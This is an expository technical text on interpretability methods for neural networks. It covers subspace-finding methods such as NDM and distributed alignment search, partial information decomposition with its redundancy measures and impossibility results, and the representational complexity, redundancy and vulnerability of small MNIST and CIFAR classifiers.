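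Before patching, Qwen gave the answer from the text about 60% of the time. Patching a block of 256 of the layer's 1,536 dimensions with values from prompts with no usable memory raised this to 100%. Patching the same block with values from the other altered prompts did not change how often Qwen gave the remembered answer. A different block, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Gemma also had blocks that affected mainly one route. Among blocks defined by the original axes, random rotations or principal components, those that affected one route tended to affect the other too.

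Without the rotation, cutting Qwen's original axes into blocks already gave many with little mutual information, but those blocks didn't separate memory from copying. Low dependence between blocks is evidently not enough to find the divisions that matter to a model's behaviour, so something else about the rotation must have helped.

Huang and Hahn say only that the blocks *mediate* the two routes, because a block could affect just one route whether it held the person's name or a sign that the name is repeated. They also picked the best of several settings for each model, so these experiments are stronger evidence that NDM can find such blocks than that it does so reliably.

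### What the method assumes

The signal-processing version first rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction. After that step, any invertible linear mixing of independent sources amounts to a rotation, so a rotation is enough to separate them. NDM rotates the original activations, so it has to assume that the model's variables are already at right angles to each other.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that networks represent independent information in separate subspaces. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on sequences produced by five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The trained models used about 11 and represented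 the processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When noise made the processes dependent, the models still started with about 10 dimensions and added more only later in training. Real text doesn't come from five independent processes, and Shai and colleagues say that finding such subspaces without supervision will need new tools.

Saha and colleagues tested the assumption on larger models by learning two subspaces from labelled pairs, using either a rotation or a more flexible linear map that can also stretch and skew the space. They checked whether an input's neighbours in each subspace shared the property that subspace was meant to capture. In an image model, a rotation made neighbours in the style subspace share the input's style 7.2 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace, and the flexible map raised this to 16.1 times. In a language model, the two maps separated grammar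 and meaning about equally well. A rotation may therefore be adequate for language but too strict for images, although these scores only measure how the activations are arranged, not how the models use them.

A rotation is linear, so it cannot undo the earlier XOR code. That code's activations fall on the same four points as those of the tidy code, so NDM would leave them unchanged, and neither block would hold the colour.

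**Independent variables.** NDM's merging step puts related variables together even if the model uses them separately. Huang and Hahn avoided testing whether NDM separates a city's country from its continent because the two share so much information that the method might merge them. Comparing blocks in pairs can also miss dependence among three or more, as in the earlier example of units holding colour, shape and their XOR. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* notes that pairwise estimates can't always recover hidden subspaces, though they often work well in practice.

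Every block in GPT-2 Small has a multiple of 32 dimensions. A variable with only a few possible values, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, probably needs far fewer, so it would share its block with something else. Independent component analysis instead looks for single directions that are independent. Its classical form finds at most one component per dimension, which fits poorly with superposition. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that early studies found it no better than sparse autoencoders, but that Liu and Han matched the autoencoders in 2026 with a version better suited to neural activations. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which cites Huang and Hahn, decomposes activations by their local geometry.

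### Searching with a hypothesis

The main alternative to NDM, distributed alignment search, starts from a guess about what the model computes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method, which also learns a rotation but chooses it by its effect on the output. A researcher first writes down a simple algorithm for the task, with named variables such as "the two objects are equal". The search then looks for a subspace that behaves like one of those variables. If the researcher replaces the values in that subspace with values from another input, the network's output should change as the algorithm's output would if its variable changed in the same way.

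*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is 1 if every replacement has the predicted effect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) sets out a version of the method with an extra subspace for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour, so the variables don't have to account for the whole layer. The original method requires a manual search for the right number of dimensions, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) avoids by learning the boundaries of the subspace along with the rotation.

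This kind of search gives each subspace a meaning from the start and tests the subspace on the model's behaviour. But a perfect score doesn't show that the researcher has found the simplest variable. In the 2023 experiments, one subspace perfectly matched the entailment relation between two words, yet it consisted of smaller parts that held the words' identities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that replacements can also mislead the search by working through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. NDM doesn't use the model's outputs when it learns a rotation, so it is less likely to exploit such a pathway.

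A more recent method needs examples of a task but no list of variables. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) fixes a number of dimensions, k, and learns the k-dimensional subspace that best preserves the model's outputs on the task when everything outside it is held at its average value. Repeating this for different values of k and layers shows how many dimensions the task needs at each layer. The method doesn't divide the subspace into separate variables, so a task that depends on a name and a position would get one subspace for both.

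## Dividing information among given neurons: unique, redundant and synergistic

Partial information decomposition (PID) works with the neurons or attention heads a network already has, whereas the subspace methods look for new directions in a layer. The neurons or heads are the sources, and the variable they carry information about is the target. In most of what follows, the sources are two neurons, S₁ and S₂, and the target, T, is some fact about the input, such as its label.

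### Why mutual information is not enough

Mutual information supplies three measurements for two neurons: I(T;S₁) and I(T;S₂) for each neuron alone, and I(T;S₁,S₂) for the pair. The obvious test compares the pair with the sum of its members:

I(T;S₁,S₂) − I(T;S₁) − I(T;S₂).

If the target is the colour in the earlier example of red and blue balls and cubes, two neurons that both copy the colour give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. In the XOR code, where one neuron holds the shape and the other holds colour XOR shape, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. A negative result therefore indicates redundancy, which is information that both neurons hold, while a positive result indicates synergy, which is information that only the pair reveals.

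Redundancy and synergy can cancel when we subtract each neuron's information about the target from the pair's. Let the target be the whole object, which has 2 bits of entropy. If one neuron stores the colour and the other the shape, the result is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Now take two neurons with four levels each, enough to store two bits. Both store the colour. The first also stores a random coin flip, and the second also stores the shape XOR that flip. Either neuron reveals the colour, but finding the shape requires both. The result is again 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, although the colour bit is redundant and the shape bit is synergistic.

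Researchers have used this difference, or its negative, since the 1950s under names such as interaction information and co-information. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) recounts that it turned out to be only the difference between synergy and redundancy, which can both be present at once. Conditional mutual information doesn't separate the pieces either, because I(T;S₁|S₂) is the sum of the information unique to S₁ and the synergistic information in the pair.

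### Three equations and four unknowns

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced PID to pull these pieces apart. They divide the pair's information into four atoms. Redundant information, R, is available from either neuron. Unique information, U₁ or U₂, is available from one neuron but not the other. Synergistic information, Syn, is available only from both together. The atoms have to add up to the three measurements:

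I(T;S₁) = R + U₁

I(T;S₂) = R + U₂

I(T;S₁,S₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + Syn.

That makes three equations for four unknowns, so the measurements alone can't settle the atoms. Once somebody defines one atom, the others follow. Most methods define R, and then

U₁ = I(T;S₁) − R

U₂ = I(T;S₂) − R

Syn = I(T;S₁,S₂) − I(T;S₁) − I(T;S₂) + R.

Each extra bit of redundancy reduces each unique atom by one bit and increases synergy by one bit. A definition that overstates redundancy therefore overstates synergy by the same amount.

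If no atom may be negative, the equations limit R to at most the smaller of I(T;S₁) and I(T;S₂), and at least the larger of zero and I(T;S₁) + I(T;S₂) − I(T;S₁,S₂). For two copies of the colour, both limits are 1 bit, so R must be 1 bit. For the tidy code with the whole object as target, R can be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

### The lattice for three or more sources

With three neurons, an atom can mix redundancy and synergy. Suppose the target is the colour, S₁ and S₂ hold its XOR code, and S₃ copies it. S₃ alone reveals the colour, and so do S₁ and S₂ together, but neither S₁ nor S₂ reveals it alone. This bit belongs to the atom {3}{12}. It is redundant because it is available from either S₃ or the pair, and the pair provides it synergistically.

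*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to list all the atoms. Each group of neurons either provides a given piece of information or doesn't. The full set of neurons must provide it, and if a group does, so does every larger group that contains it. Each pattern of yes and no answers that obeys these rules is one atom. For {3}{12}, the answer is no for {1} and {2}, and yes for {3}, {12}, {13}, {23} and {123}. The name lists only the groups with a yes that contain no smaller group with a yes.

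Williams and Beer arrange the atoms in a lattice, a diagram that shows which kinds of redundancy include which others. One collection of groups sits below another if every group in the upper one contains a group from the lower one. For example, {1}{3} sits below {3}{12}, because {3} contains {3} and {12} contains {1}. Whatever S₁ and S₃ each provide alone is also available from S₃ and from the pair S₁ and S₂. To get the atom itself, we take the total redundancy between S₃ and that pair, R({3}{12}), and subtract every atom below it:

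Π({3}{12}) = R({3}{12}) − Π({1}{3}) − Π({2}{3}) − Π({1}{2}{3}),

where Π is the size of an atom. In the example, the first term is 1 bit and the others are zero. Working upwards from the bottom of the lattice in this way gives every atom.

The lattice organises the atoms but doesn't determine their values, as Finn and Lizier note in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018). Three neurons have 18 atoms but only seven equations. The number of atoms rises to 166 for four neurons, 7,579 for five and over 7.8 million for six, but six neurons give only 63 equations.

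Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. They suggest calculating only the atoms of interest, decomposing small subsets of sources, such as all triplets, and combining the results, or using summaries that don't require choosing a redundancy measure. However, "unique" always means unique among the sources included, so information that looks unique in a subset may not be unique in the full set. If we decompose only S₁ and S₃ in the example above, the colour looks unique to S₃, although S₁ and S₂ together also provide it.

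### Three measures of redundancy

Williams and Beer proposed a measure of redundancy along with the lattice. For each value of the target, they compute how much information each source gives about that value, keep the smaller amount, and average over the values. One of their examples has three equally likely outcomes, which we can call a ball, a cube and a cylinder. One neuron responds only to cubes and the other only to cylinders. Their measure gives 0.585 bits of redundancy, since either neuron narrows three possibilities to at most two. It gives a third of a bit to each of the other three atoms.

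Minimum mutual information simplifies this by averaging first:

R = min{I(T;S₁), I(T;S₂)}.

It is popular because it is easy to calculate. But it leaves at least one neuron with no unique information, whatever the neurons carry. In the example with three shapes, each neuron carries 0.918 bits, so all 0.918 bits count as redundant and neither neuron has any unique information, even though they respond to different shapes.

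Bertschinger and colleagues, and independently Griffith and Koch, start from a different idea. They argue that redundant and unique information should depend only on how each source relates to the target, regardless of how the sources relate to each other. So they consider every joint distribution Q in which S₁ has its true relation to T and S₂ has its true relation to T. Among these, they look for the one in which the pair carries the least information about the target. Synergy is whatever the real pair carries beyond that minimum:

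Syn = I(T;S₁,S₂) − min over Q of I_Q(T;S₁,S₂).

The justification for this is that a neuron has no unique information exactly when the other neuron is at least as useful for every possible decision about the target. The optimisation, often called BROJA, works only for two sources.

The third measure, shared exclusions, comes from Makkeh and colleagues. Imagine two observers who each see one neuron. If the first sees the value s₁ and the second sees s₂, both can be sure that "S₁ is s₁ or S₂ is s₂" is true. Redundancy is the information this shared statement gives about the actual value of the target, t, averaged over all cases:

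R = average of log₂ [P(t | s₁ or s₂) / P(t)].

On the three shapes, the optimisation gives 0.25 bits of redundancy and the shared-exclusions measure gives 0.39 bits. All four measures, including Williams and Beer's own, give different values for these two simple neurons.

### The AND gate

If one neuron encodes the colour and the other the shape, and the target is whether the object is a red ball, then the target is the logical AND of the two neurons. One object in four is a red ball, so the target has 0.811 bits of entropy. If the colour neuron encodes blue, the object is certainly not a red ball. If it encodes red, the object is equally likely to be a red ball or not. Knowing the colour therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so the colour neuron carries 0.311 bits about the target. The shape neuron carries the same amount.

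Under minimum mutual information, the redundancy R is 0.311 bits, both unique terms are 0, and the synergy Syn is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 + 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

Two independent neurons can still share information about the target. "Blue" and "cube" each rule out a red ball, so for a blue cube either neuron is enough. This redundancy, which researchers call mechanistic, comes from the way the target combines the sources. The measure's zeros for unique information are harder to defend, because for a blue ball only the colour neuron rules out a red ball.

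The optimisation gives the same values by a different method. Both neurons have the same statistical relation to the target, so one permitted distribution Q makes them always equal, and two equal neurons carry no more information than one. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 redundancy measures, reports the objection that the optimisation overstates redundancy by correlating the sources artificially. The AND gate is a clear case of this, because the real neurons are independent.

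The shared-exclusions method calculates redundancy for each of the four objects separately, then averages the results. For a blue cube, the shared statement is "blue or cube", which excludes only the red ball. The probability of the right answer rises from 3/4 to 1, which gives 0.415 bits. For a red ball, "red or ball" raises it from 1/4 to 1/3, which also gives 0.415 bits. For a blue ball, "blue or ball" excludes only the red cube, and the probability of the right answer falls from 3/4 to 2/3, which gives −0.170 bits. A red cube gives the same value. The average redundancy is 0.123 bits, which leaves 0.189 bits unique to each neuron and 0.311 bits of synergy.

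### A target that copies two bits

If the target is instead the object itself, the same two neurons each carry one of its two independent bits, one the colour and the other the shape. Minimum mutual information and Williams and Beer's own measure both give 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. In *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), Harder and colleagues criticised Williams and Beer's measure for counting information as the same when only the amount is the same.

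The object determines both neurons, so the only permitted Q is the true distribution. The optimisation therefore gives the desired answer of zero redundancy, 1 unique bit for each neuron, and no synergy.

| Target | Measure | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball or not (AND) | Minimum; optimisation | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red ball or not (AND) | Shared exclusions | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.311 |
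| The object (two-bit copy) | Minimum | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The object (two-bit copy) | Optimisation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The object (two-bit copy) | Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| Colour XOR shape | Minimum; optimisation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour XOR shape | Shared exclusions | −0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

Minimum mutual information cannot distinguish the earlier pair of four-level neurons, which has one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, from the tidy code. It gives both the same atoms because it depends only on the three mutual information values, which are the same in both cases. The optimisation does distinguish them, giving 1 bit of redundancy for the four-level neurons and 0 for the tidy code.

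But the optimisation also gives an odd result in the table. The two neurons share 0.311 bits about whether the object is a red ball but none about which object it is, even though knowing which object it is tells you whether it is a red ball. Adding detail to the target has therefore made the shared information disappear, which never happens with minimum mutual information.

### Properties that cannot all hold

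One might hope for a better measure without such oddities, but several proofs limit what any measure can achieve. They involve four properties, each of which sounds reasonable:

- Local positivity: no atom is negative.
- Independent identity: two independent sources share nothing about a target that simply copies them. This is a weaker form of Harder and colleagues' identity property, which sets the redundancy about such a target equal to the mutual information between the sources.
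- Re-encoding invariance: renaming the values of a variable changes nothing. Calling the four objects A, B, C and D should leave every atom as it was.
- The target chain rule: redundancy about a target with two components is the redundancy about the first, plus the redundancy about the second given the first. Mutual information has a chain rule of this kind.

The first three properties conflict as soon as there are three sources. Rauh and colleagues proved the original version of this result in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014), assuming the full identity property and Williams and Beer's axioms. Matthias and colleagues showed that independent identity is enough in place of the full identity property, and that the original proof had used re-encoding invariance without stating it.

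The proof needs only three neurons, which hold the colour, the shape and colour XOR shape. The target is the object, which has only 2 bits. Each neuron carries 1 bit about the object, for a total of 3, so if no atom is negative, at least two of the neurons must share information about it. But any two neurons are independent and together determine the object, so the object is a copy of that pair apart from the names of its values. By independent identity, no two neurons can then share information about the object, which is a contradiction.

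Matthias and colleagues proved the other conflict, in which the chain rule is incompatible with local positivity and re-encoding invariance together. This conflict needs only two sources and doesn't involve the identity property. Suppose the neurons hold the colour and the shape, and we describe the object by its colour and by X, the XOR of colour and shape.

1. Take the colour first. The shape neuron has no information about the colour, so the neurons share nothing about it. Given the colour, the colour neuron has nothing to add about X, so again they share nothing. The total is 0 bits.
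2. Take X first. Neither neuron alone has any information about X, so they share nothing. Given X, each neuron determines the colour, so they share 1 bit. The total is 1 bit.

The target is the same in both cases, with its two components in a different order. The proof works without full local positivity, as long as a source with no information about the target shares none of it, and two sources that each determine the target share all of it. Liardi and colleagues independently proved a closely related result, that the chain rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's original axioms. Under these axioms, the order of the sources doesn't matter, a single source's redundancy equals its mutual information with the target, and adding a source never increases redundancy.

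Any two of the three properties in this second conflict can hold together. Williams and Beer's measure lacks the chain rule, and shared exclusions lack local positivity. Matthias and colleagues also constructed a decomposition that has the chain rule and local positivity but lacks re-encoding invariance, because its atoms depend on the order in which the target's components are listed.

### What to give up

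People who still use PID disagree about which property to give up. Matthias and colleagues think re-encoding invariance is the least negotiable, since uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature shouldn't depend on whether the forecast is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Liardi and colleagues are more willing to relax it. If the target is written as "colour and shape", its components show which neuron supplied what, and the intuition behind independent identity relies on those components. Renaming the outcomes A to D hides them, which makes it less obvious that "red" and "ball" share nothing, because each rules out the blue cube.

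For a network, whether the decomposition should respect the target's components may depend on the target. A class label such as "sparrow" has no components. If the target combines several properties, it might be reasonable to respect them, but the atoms would then no longer depend on the probabilities alone.

More radically, Kolchinsky drops the rule that the atoms add up, and defines redundancy separately from union information, the information available from at least one source. Matthias and colleagues object that the atoms then lose their meaning. Any information S₁ carries about the target is either also in S₂ or not, so its redundant and unique parts should add up to I(T;S₁).

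*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) argues against a possible compromise, which is to keep the lattice but change which atoms enter the sum. It constructs two systems of three sources that have the same atoms under its axioms but different total information, so no rule for adding those atoms could give the right total for both. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses independent identity to work out the atoms for each pair of the colour, shape and XOR neurons, and finds that together these atoms exceed the 2 bits available. Liardi and colleagues point out, about an earlier argument of this kind, that an excess is a contradiction only if no atom may be negative, because a negative atom elsewhere could cancel the excess.

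Riedl and Rosas accept that some of the aims behind the measures are incompatible and conclude that no measure is best for everything. They add that many of the measures agree in practical cases. However, the two-bit copy shows that two popular measures can differ widely when the target has more than one component.

Matthias and colleagues also cite other researchers' "infomorphic" networks, in which each neuron learns by increasing chosen atoms, such as redundancy. These networks learn a range of tasks, so the atoms can be useful as training objectives. Matthias and colleagues acknowledge that an atom called "redundancy" can be useful in this way even if it isn't a valid measure of redundancy. The results therefore don't help someone who wants to describe what information two neurons hold.

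### Negative atoms

The last row of the table has −0.585 bits of redundancy. For a blue cube, colour XOR shape is 0. One observer sees blue and the other sees a cube, so both know "blue or cube". That leaves the blue cube, the blue ball and the red cube, and only the blue cube gives 0. The probability of the right answer has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, which gives log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. The same happens for every object, so the average is also −0.585 bits.

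Information about a single case can be negative in ordinary information theory. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, call an observation misinformative if it makes the outcome that occurred seem less likely. But ordinary mutual information is never negative on average, so a negative average atom needs a separate justification. For shared exclusions, the justification is that the measure is an informative part minus a misinformative part, neither of which can be negative. For XOR, these parts are 0.415 bits and 1 bit, which gives −0.585 bits.

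The other atoms in that row are still hard to interpret. Each neuron alone has no information about the target, yet it has 0.585 bits of unique information, which its redundant atom of −0.585 bits cancels. Finn and Lizier's measure also allows negative atoms, and it gives strange results in an even simpler case, where the target is the colour. A colour neuron and a shape neuron then share 1 bit about the target, and the shape neuron has −1 bit of unique information. When atoms can be negative, it makes little sense to say that 40% of a layer's information is synergistic, because such percentages can exceed 100%.

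### Continuous activations

All of this assumes that the mutual information values are finite, which for real-valued activations requires noise or rounding. Rounded activations are discrete, so any of the measures can apply. Fewer measures work for activations that stay continuous. Minimum mutual information requires only estimates of the mutual information values, and Makkeh and colleagues' measure has a continuous version, but many of the others exist only for discrete or Gaussian variables.

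Barrett showed that minimum mutual information, Williams and Beer's measure, Harder and colleagues' measure and the optimisation all give the same atoms when two sources and a one-dimensional target are jointly Gaussian. For example, suppose two independent Gaussian neurons each have variance 1 and the target is their sum plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each neuron carries ½ log₂(3/2) = 0.292 bits about the target, and the pair carries ½ log₂ 3 = 0.792 bits. All four measures give 0.292 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

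This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all four measures depend only on how each source relates to the target and so share the assumption that critics of the optimisation dispute. The agreement also doesn't extend to targets with several dimensions, where the two-bit copy problem recurs.

The inconsistency proofs use discrete examples. Matthias and colleagues point out that the proofs might not rule out a measure restricted to continuous variables, and this question is still open.

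### Choosing a measure

It helps to calculate the three mutual information values, and the limits they set on redundancy, before choosing a measure. If the limits are close together, every measure without negative atoms will give nearly the same answer, but if they are far apart, much of the result will depend on the measure.

For two discrete sources, the optimisation is a sensible default. It satisfies 16 of the roughly 20 properties in Liardi and colleagues' comparison, more than any other measure, and it distinguishes sources that carry the same information from sources that carry only the same amount. One source can be a neuron and the other the rest of a small layer, which shows what that neuron holds that the others don't. The main restriction is that the measure has no chain rule, so when a target has several components, we can't decompose the information about each in turn and add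 up the results.

The optimisation is unavailable with three or more sources. Only three of the 19 measures guarantee that no atom is negative in that case, among them Williams and Beer's and minimum mutual information, and all three fail independent identity, as the proof implies they must. Minimum mutual information is reasonable for putting an upper bound on redundancy about a yes-or-no label, but it is a poor choice for showing that two neurons hold the same content. Shared exclusions suit someone who needs the chain rule, or who wants to train a network on the atoms, since the measure changes smoothly with the probabilities. However, its atoms can be negative, and anyone who reports negative atoms should explain what they mean.

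Sampling error needs as much care as the choice of measure, because much of it appears as synergy. Direct counting overestimates information, and this bias grows with the number of states, so it inflates the estimate for the pair more than the estimates for the single neurons. Repeating the decomposition with shuffled labels shows how much synergy would appear by chance.

A claim that one part of a network is more synergistic than another should hold under more than one measure. Minimum mutual information and the optimisation agree on the AND and XOR gates, so a second measure is a real test only if it treats the sources differently, as shared exclusions do.

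## Applying the decomposition to the layers of a trained network

The full decomposition is practical only for layers of up to five neurons. Researchers who study trained networks therefore keep the layers small, look at a few neurons at a time, or calculate a summary of the atoms. Ehrlich and colleagues use a summary called representational complexity, which is the average number of neurons someone has to read at once to get a piece of information about the label.

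### Counting the neurons needed

An atom's name lists the smallest groups of neurons that provide it, and the size of the smallest group, m, is the number of neurons needed. The atom {3}{12} is available from neuron 3 alone, so its m is 1. The atom {12}{345} needs at least two neurons, so its m is 2. Representational complexity is the average of m, with each atom weighted by its size:

C = Σ Π(α) m(α) / I(T;S₁,…,Sₙ),

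where Π(α) is the size of atom α. If no atom is negative, C is 1 when single neurons provide all the information and n when only the whole layer provides any.

Ehrlich and colleagues measure redundancy with shared exclusions, and they computed the complexity C of small codes with equally likely labels. A one-hot code, in which each label has its own neuron that is 1 for that label and 0 for the others, has a complexity of 1. Four binary neurons that encode 16 labels in binary have a complexity of 1.67. A thresholded XOR of two neurons with eight levels each, where the label is 1 if exactly one neuron is in its upper half, has a complexity of 1.89. The same task with three neurons has a complexity of 2.83.

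These values depend on the redundancy measure. If one neuron holds an object's colour, another holds its shape, and the label is the object itself, the atoms in the previous section give a complexity of 1.21 under shared exclusions, 1.5 under minimum mutual information and 1 under the optimisation.

Shared exclusions also give an odd result if the label is just the colour. The statement "S₁ is s₁ or S₂ is s₂" raises the probability of the right colour from 1/2 to 2/3, so the two neurons have 0.415 bits of redundancy, although the shape neuron carries no information about colour. The synergy is then also 0.415 bits, and the complexity is 1.42. The XOR code for colour has the same synergy and complexity, so in this case C doesn't distinguish a neuron that copies the colour from a pair that encodes it only jointly. With eight levels per neuron, the complexity is about 1.55 for the copy and 1.9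 for the XOR code. A complexity above 1 doesn't prove that the information is spread over several neurons, because irrelevant neurons can also raise it.

### Complexity falls during training

Ehrlich and colleagues trained 20 networks on MNIST. Each had 784 input pixels, three successive layers of five neurons, and ten one-hot outputs. Every neuron had eight activation levels. During training, the network rounded each activation up or down at random, with the nearer level more likely, which made training more robust. The networks classified 99.9% of the training images and about 95% of the test images correctly.

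Complexity fell during training in all three small layers and was lower in the later layers. It approached 1, the complexity of the one-hot output, so the hidden layers might have been taking on the output's format. To check this, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the ten outputs with four that encode the digit in binary, a code with a complexity of 1.46. The complexity of the hidden layers rose briefly after about ten passes through the data and then fell below 1.46, so the output format doesn't explain the fall.

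The same thing happened on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ehrlich and colleagues put three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, in front of fully connected layers of 128, 32, 5 and 5 neurons. They quantised only the fully connected layers. The ten networks reached 99.9% accuracy on the training images and 68.9% on the test images. Complexity in the two five-neuron layers stayed roughly level for about ten passes, then fell close to 1. It was again lower in the later layer.

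Other summaries agree only partly with C. Reing and colleagues proposed one in 2021 that measures how much the average uncertainty about the label falls as a randomly chosen group grows by one neuron. On the MNIST networks, its value fell only early in training, stayed higher than C, and didn't decrease from layer to layer. Part of the difference comes from how the two summaries choose neurons. If one of five neurons holds the whole label and the others hold nothing, finding it by picking at random takes three readings on average, but only one if you know which neuron to read. C is meant to count neurons in the second way. Ehrlich and colleagues count C's steady fall across layers as evidence for their measure because they expect networks to behave that way, but this is weak support if the expectation itself is in question.

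### Training images and test images

Ehrlich and colleagues treat the training images as the whole population, which lets them calculate the probabilities exactly. The result then describes how the network encodes those images and may not hold for new ones. On test images, complexity was consistently higher late in training.

The gap was much wider when Ehrlich and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that the networks could only memorise them. These networks reached 30% accuracy on the training images and 10%, or chance, on the test images. Complexity on both sets peaked after about 200 passes, then fell on the training images but stayed high on the test images. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest that the measure could help researchers study overfitting, though they draw no firm conclusion.

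Sampling error, which tends to appear as synergy, could produce the same gap. Shuffled test labels have no connection with the images, so no layer can carry real information about them. But with 32,768 possible patterns and only about 60,000 test images, estimates from direct counting would still be above zero by chance, and this would raise C. The smaller gap with real labels may also be partly due to sampling error.

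### Layers with more than five neurons

The simplest way to study a larger layer is to decompose a random sample of its neurons. Ehrlich and colleagues drew samples of five from a ten-neuron layer, and complexity again fell over training, but it varied a lot from sample to sample. The samples don't limit the true complexity in either direction, even if no atom is negative:

- **The sample can be too low.** Suppose one neuron holds the colour, and the shape is available only from the XOR of nine others. The true complexity is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. A sample of five that includes the colour neuron contains no information about the shape, so its complexity is 1.
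- **The sample can be too high.** Suppose two neurons hold the XOR code for colour and a third neuron copies the colour. The true complexity is 1, but a sample that misses the third neuron gives 2.

Grouping works better because it keeps every neuron. If we combine the neurons into groups of d and treat each group as one source, then

C(groups) ≤ C(neurons) ≤ d · C(groups).

If a piece of information requires two groups of neurons, it requires at least one neuron from each group and at most every neuron in both. For ten neurons in five pairs, a grouped complexity of 1.2 means that the true complexity is between 1.2 and 2.4. Ehrlich and colleagues grouped the ten-neuron layer this way and found that its complexity fell over training much as it did in the five-neuron layers.

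The proof takes a weighted average of the atoms, so it works only if no atom is negative. Ehrlich and colleagues don't state this condition, which shared exclusions can violate. They do acknowledge that the bounds are too wide for large layers. A layer of 1,000 neurons in five groups has d = 200, so a grouped complexity of 1.2 would allow anything from 1.2 to 240.

### Two averages that need no redundancy measure

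In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) summarise the atoms without choosing a redundancy measure and without the growth in the number of atoms. An atom's degree of redundancy, r, is the number of neurons that each provide it alone. Its degree of vulnerability, v, is the number of neurons whose individual removal would make it unavailable. The atom {3}{12} has r = 1, because only neuron 3 provides it alone, and v = 0, because it is still available after any one neuron is removed.

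The averages of r and v, weighted by the size of the atoms, are

average redundancy = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y)

average vulnerability = Σ I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ) / I(X;Y),

where Y is the target, X is the whole layer, and X₋ⱼ is every neuron except neuron j. (Elsewhere in this reference, X is the input and Y the representation.) The first formula works because I(Xᵢ;Y) is the sum of all the atoms that neuron i provides alone. Adding these sums over all the neurons counts each atom r times. The second works because I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ) is the sum of the atoms that disappear without neuron j, so the total counts each atom v times. No step requires the size of any individual atom, and the number of terms grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

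In the earlier AND gate, each neuron carries 0.311 bits and the pair carries 0.811, so average redundancy is (0.311 + 0.311)/0.811 = 0.77. Each neuron adds 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits to the other, so average vulnerability is (0.5 + 0.5)/0.811 = 1.23. Both averages are the same under every redundancy measure, but the gate's representational complexity is 1.38 under shared exclusions and 1.62 under the optimisation.

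With two neurons, the averages always add up to 2, so the second average can be calculated from the first. With three or more neurons, the averages can vary separately. Suppose the label Y is 0, 1 or 2, and three neurons hold the remainders of q, q + Y and q + 2Y after division by 3, where q is a random number. No neuron reveals the label alone, but any two together do, so both averages are 0.

The table compares these averages with Ehrlich and colleagues' values of C.

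| Code | Complexity | Average redundancy | Average vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labels, one-hot | 1 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Four labels in two bits, two copies of each bit | 1.21 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 labels, four binary neurons | 1.67 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR of two eight-level neurons | 1.89 | 0 | 2 |
| XOR of three eight-level neurons | 2.83 | 0 | 3 |

If no atom is negative, an average redundancy below 0.5 means that more than half the information cannot be obtained from any single neuron, and an average vulnerability below 0.5 means that more than half remains available after the loss of any one neuron.

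However, redundancy and synergy can still cancel in the averages. Gutknecht and colleagues give an example with four neurons and a two-bit target. Two neurons reveal the first bit only through their XOR, and the other two each copy the second bit. Both averages are 1, the same as if each bit were in just one neuron. Calculating the averages for each pair separately reveals the difference, but only if someone already suspects which neurons belong together.

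### Redundancy and vulnerability in a classifier

Gutknecht and colleagues calculated both averages for ten MNIST classifiers of the kind Ehrlich and colleagues used, again with three layers of five neurons and eight levels per neuron. Average redundancy rose sharply in the first pass through the data. By the end of training, it was lowest in the first layer in every run, but the order of the other two varied between runs. Average vulnerability fell over training in every layer and every run, and was highest in the first layer. The main trends were the same with six and ten levels per neuron.

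These results help to explain the fall in complexity. C can approach 1 either because the label information moves into one neuron or because many neurons come to hold it. The rise in redundancy and the fall in vulnerability suggest that many neurons come to hold it.

Gutknecht and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time by fixing their activation at zero. A neuron's own term in the vulnerability formula predicted the fall in test accuracy well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 overall and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the three layers. The size of a neuron's weights, how much its activation varied and a standard measure from network pruning were inconsistent predictors.

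Removing neuron j raises the remaining uncertainty about the label by exactly I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ), and no later processing can recover that loss. The actual damage can be greater, because the later layers were trained with the neuron in place and may not use the remaining copies of its information.

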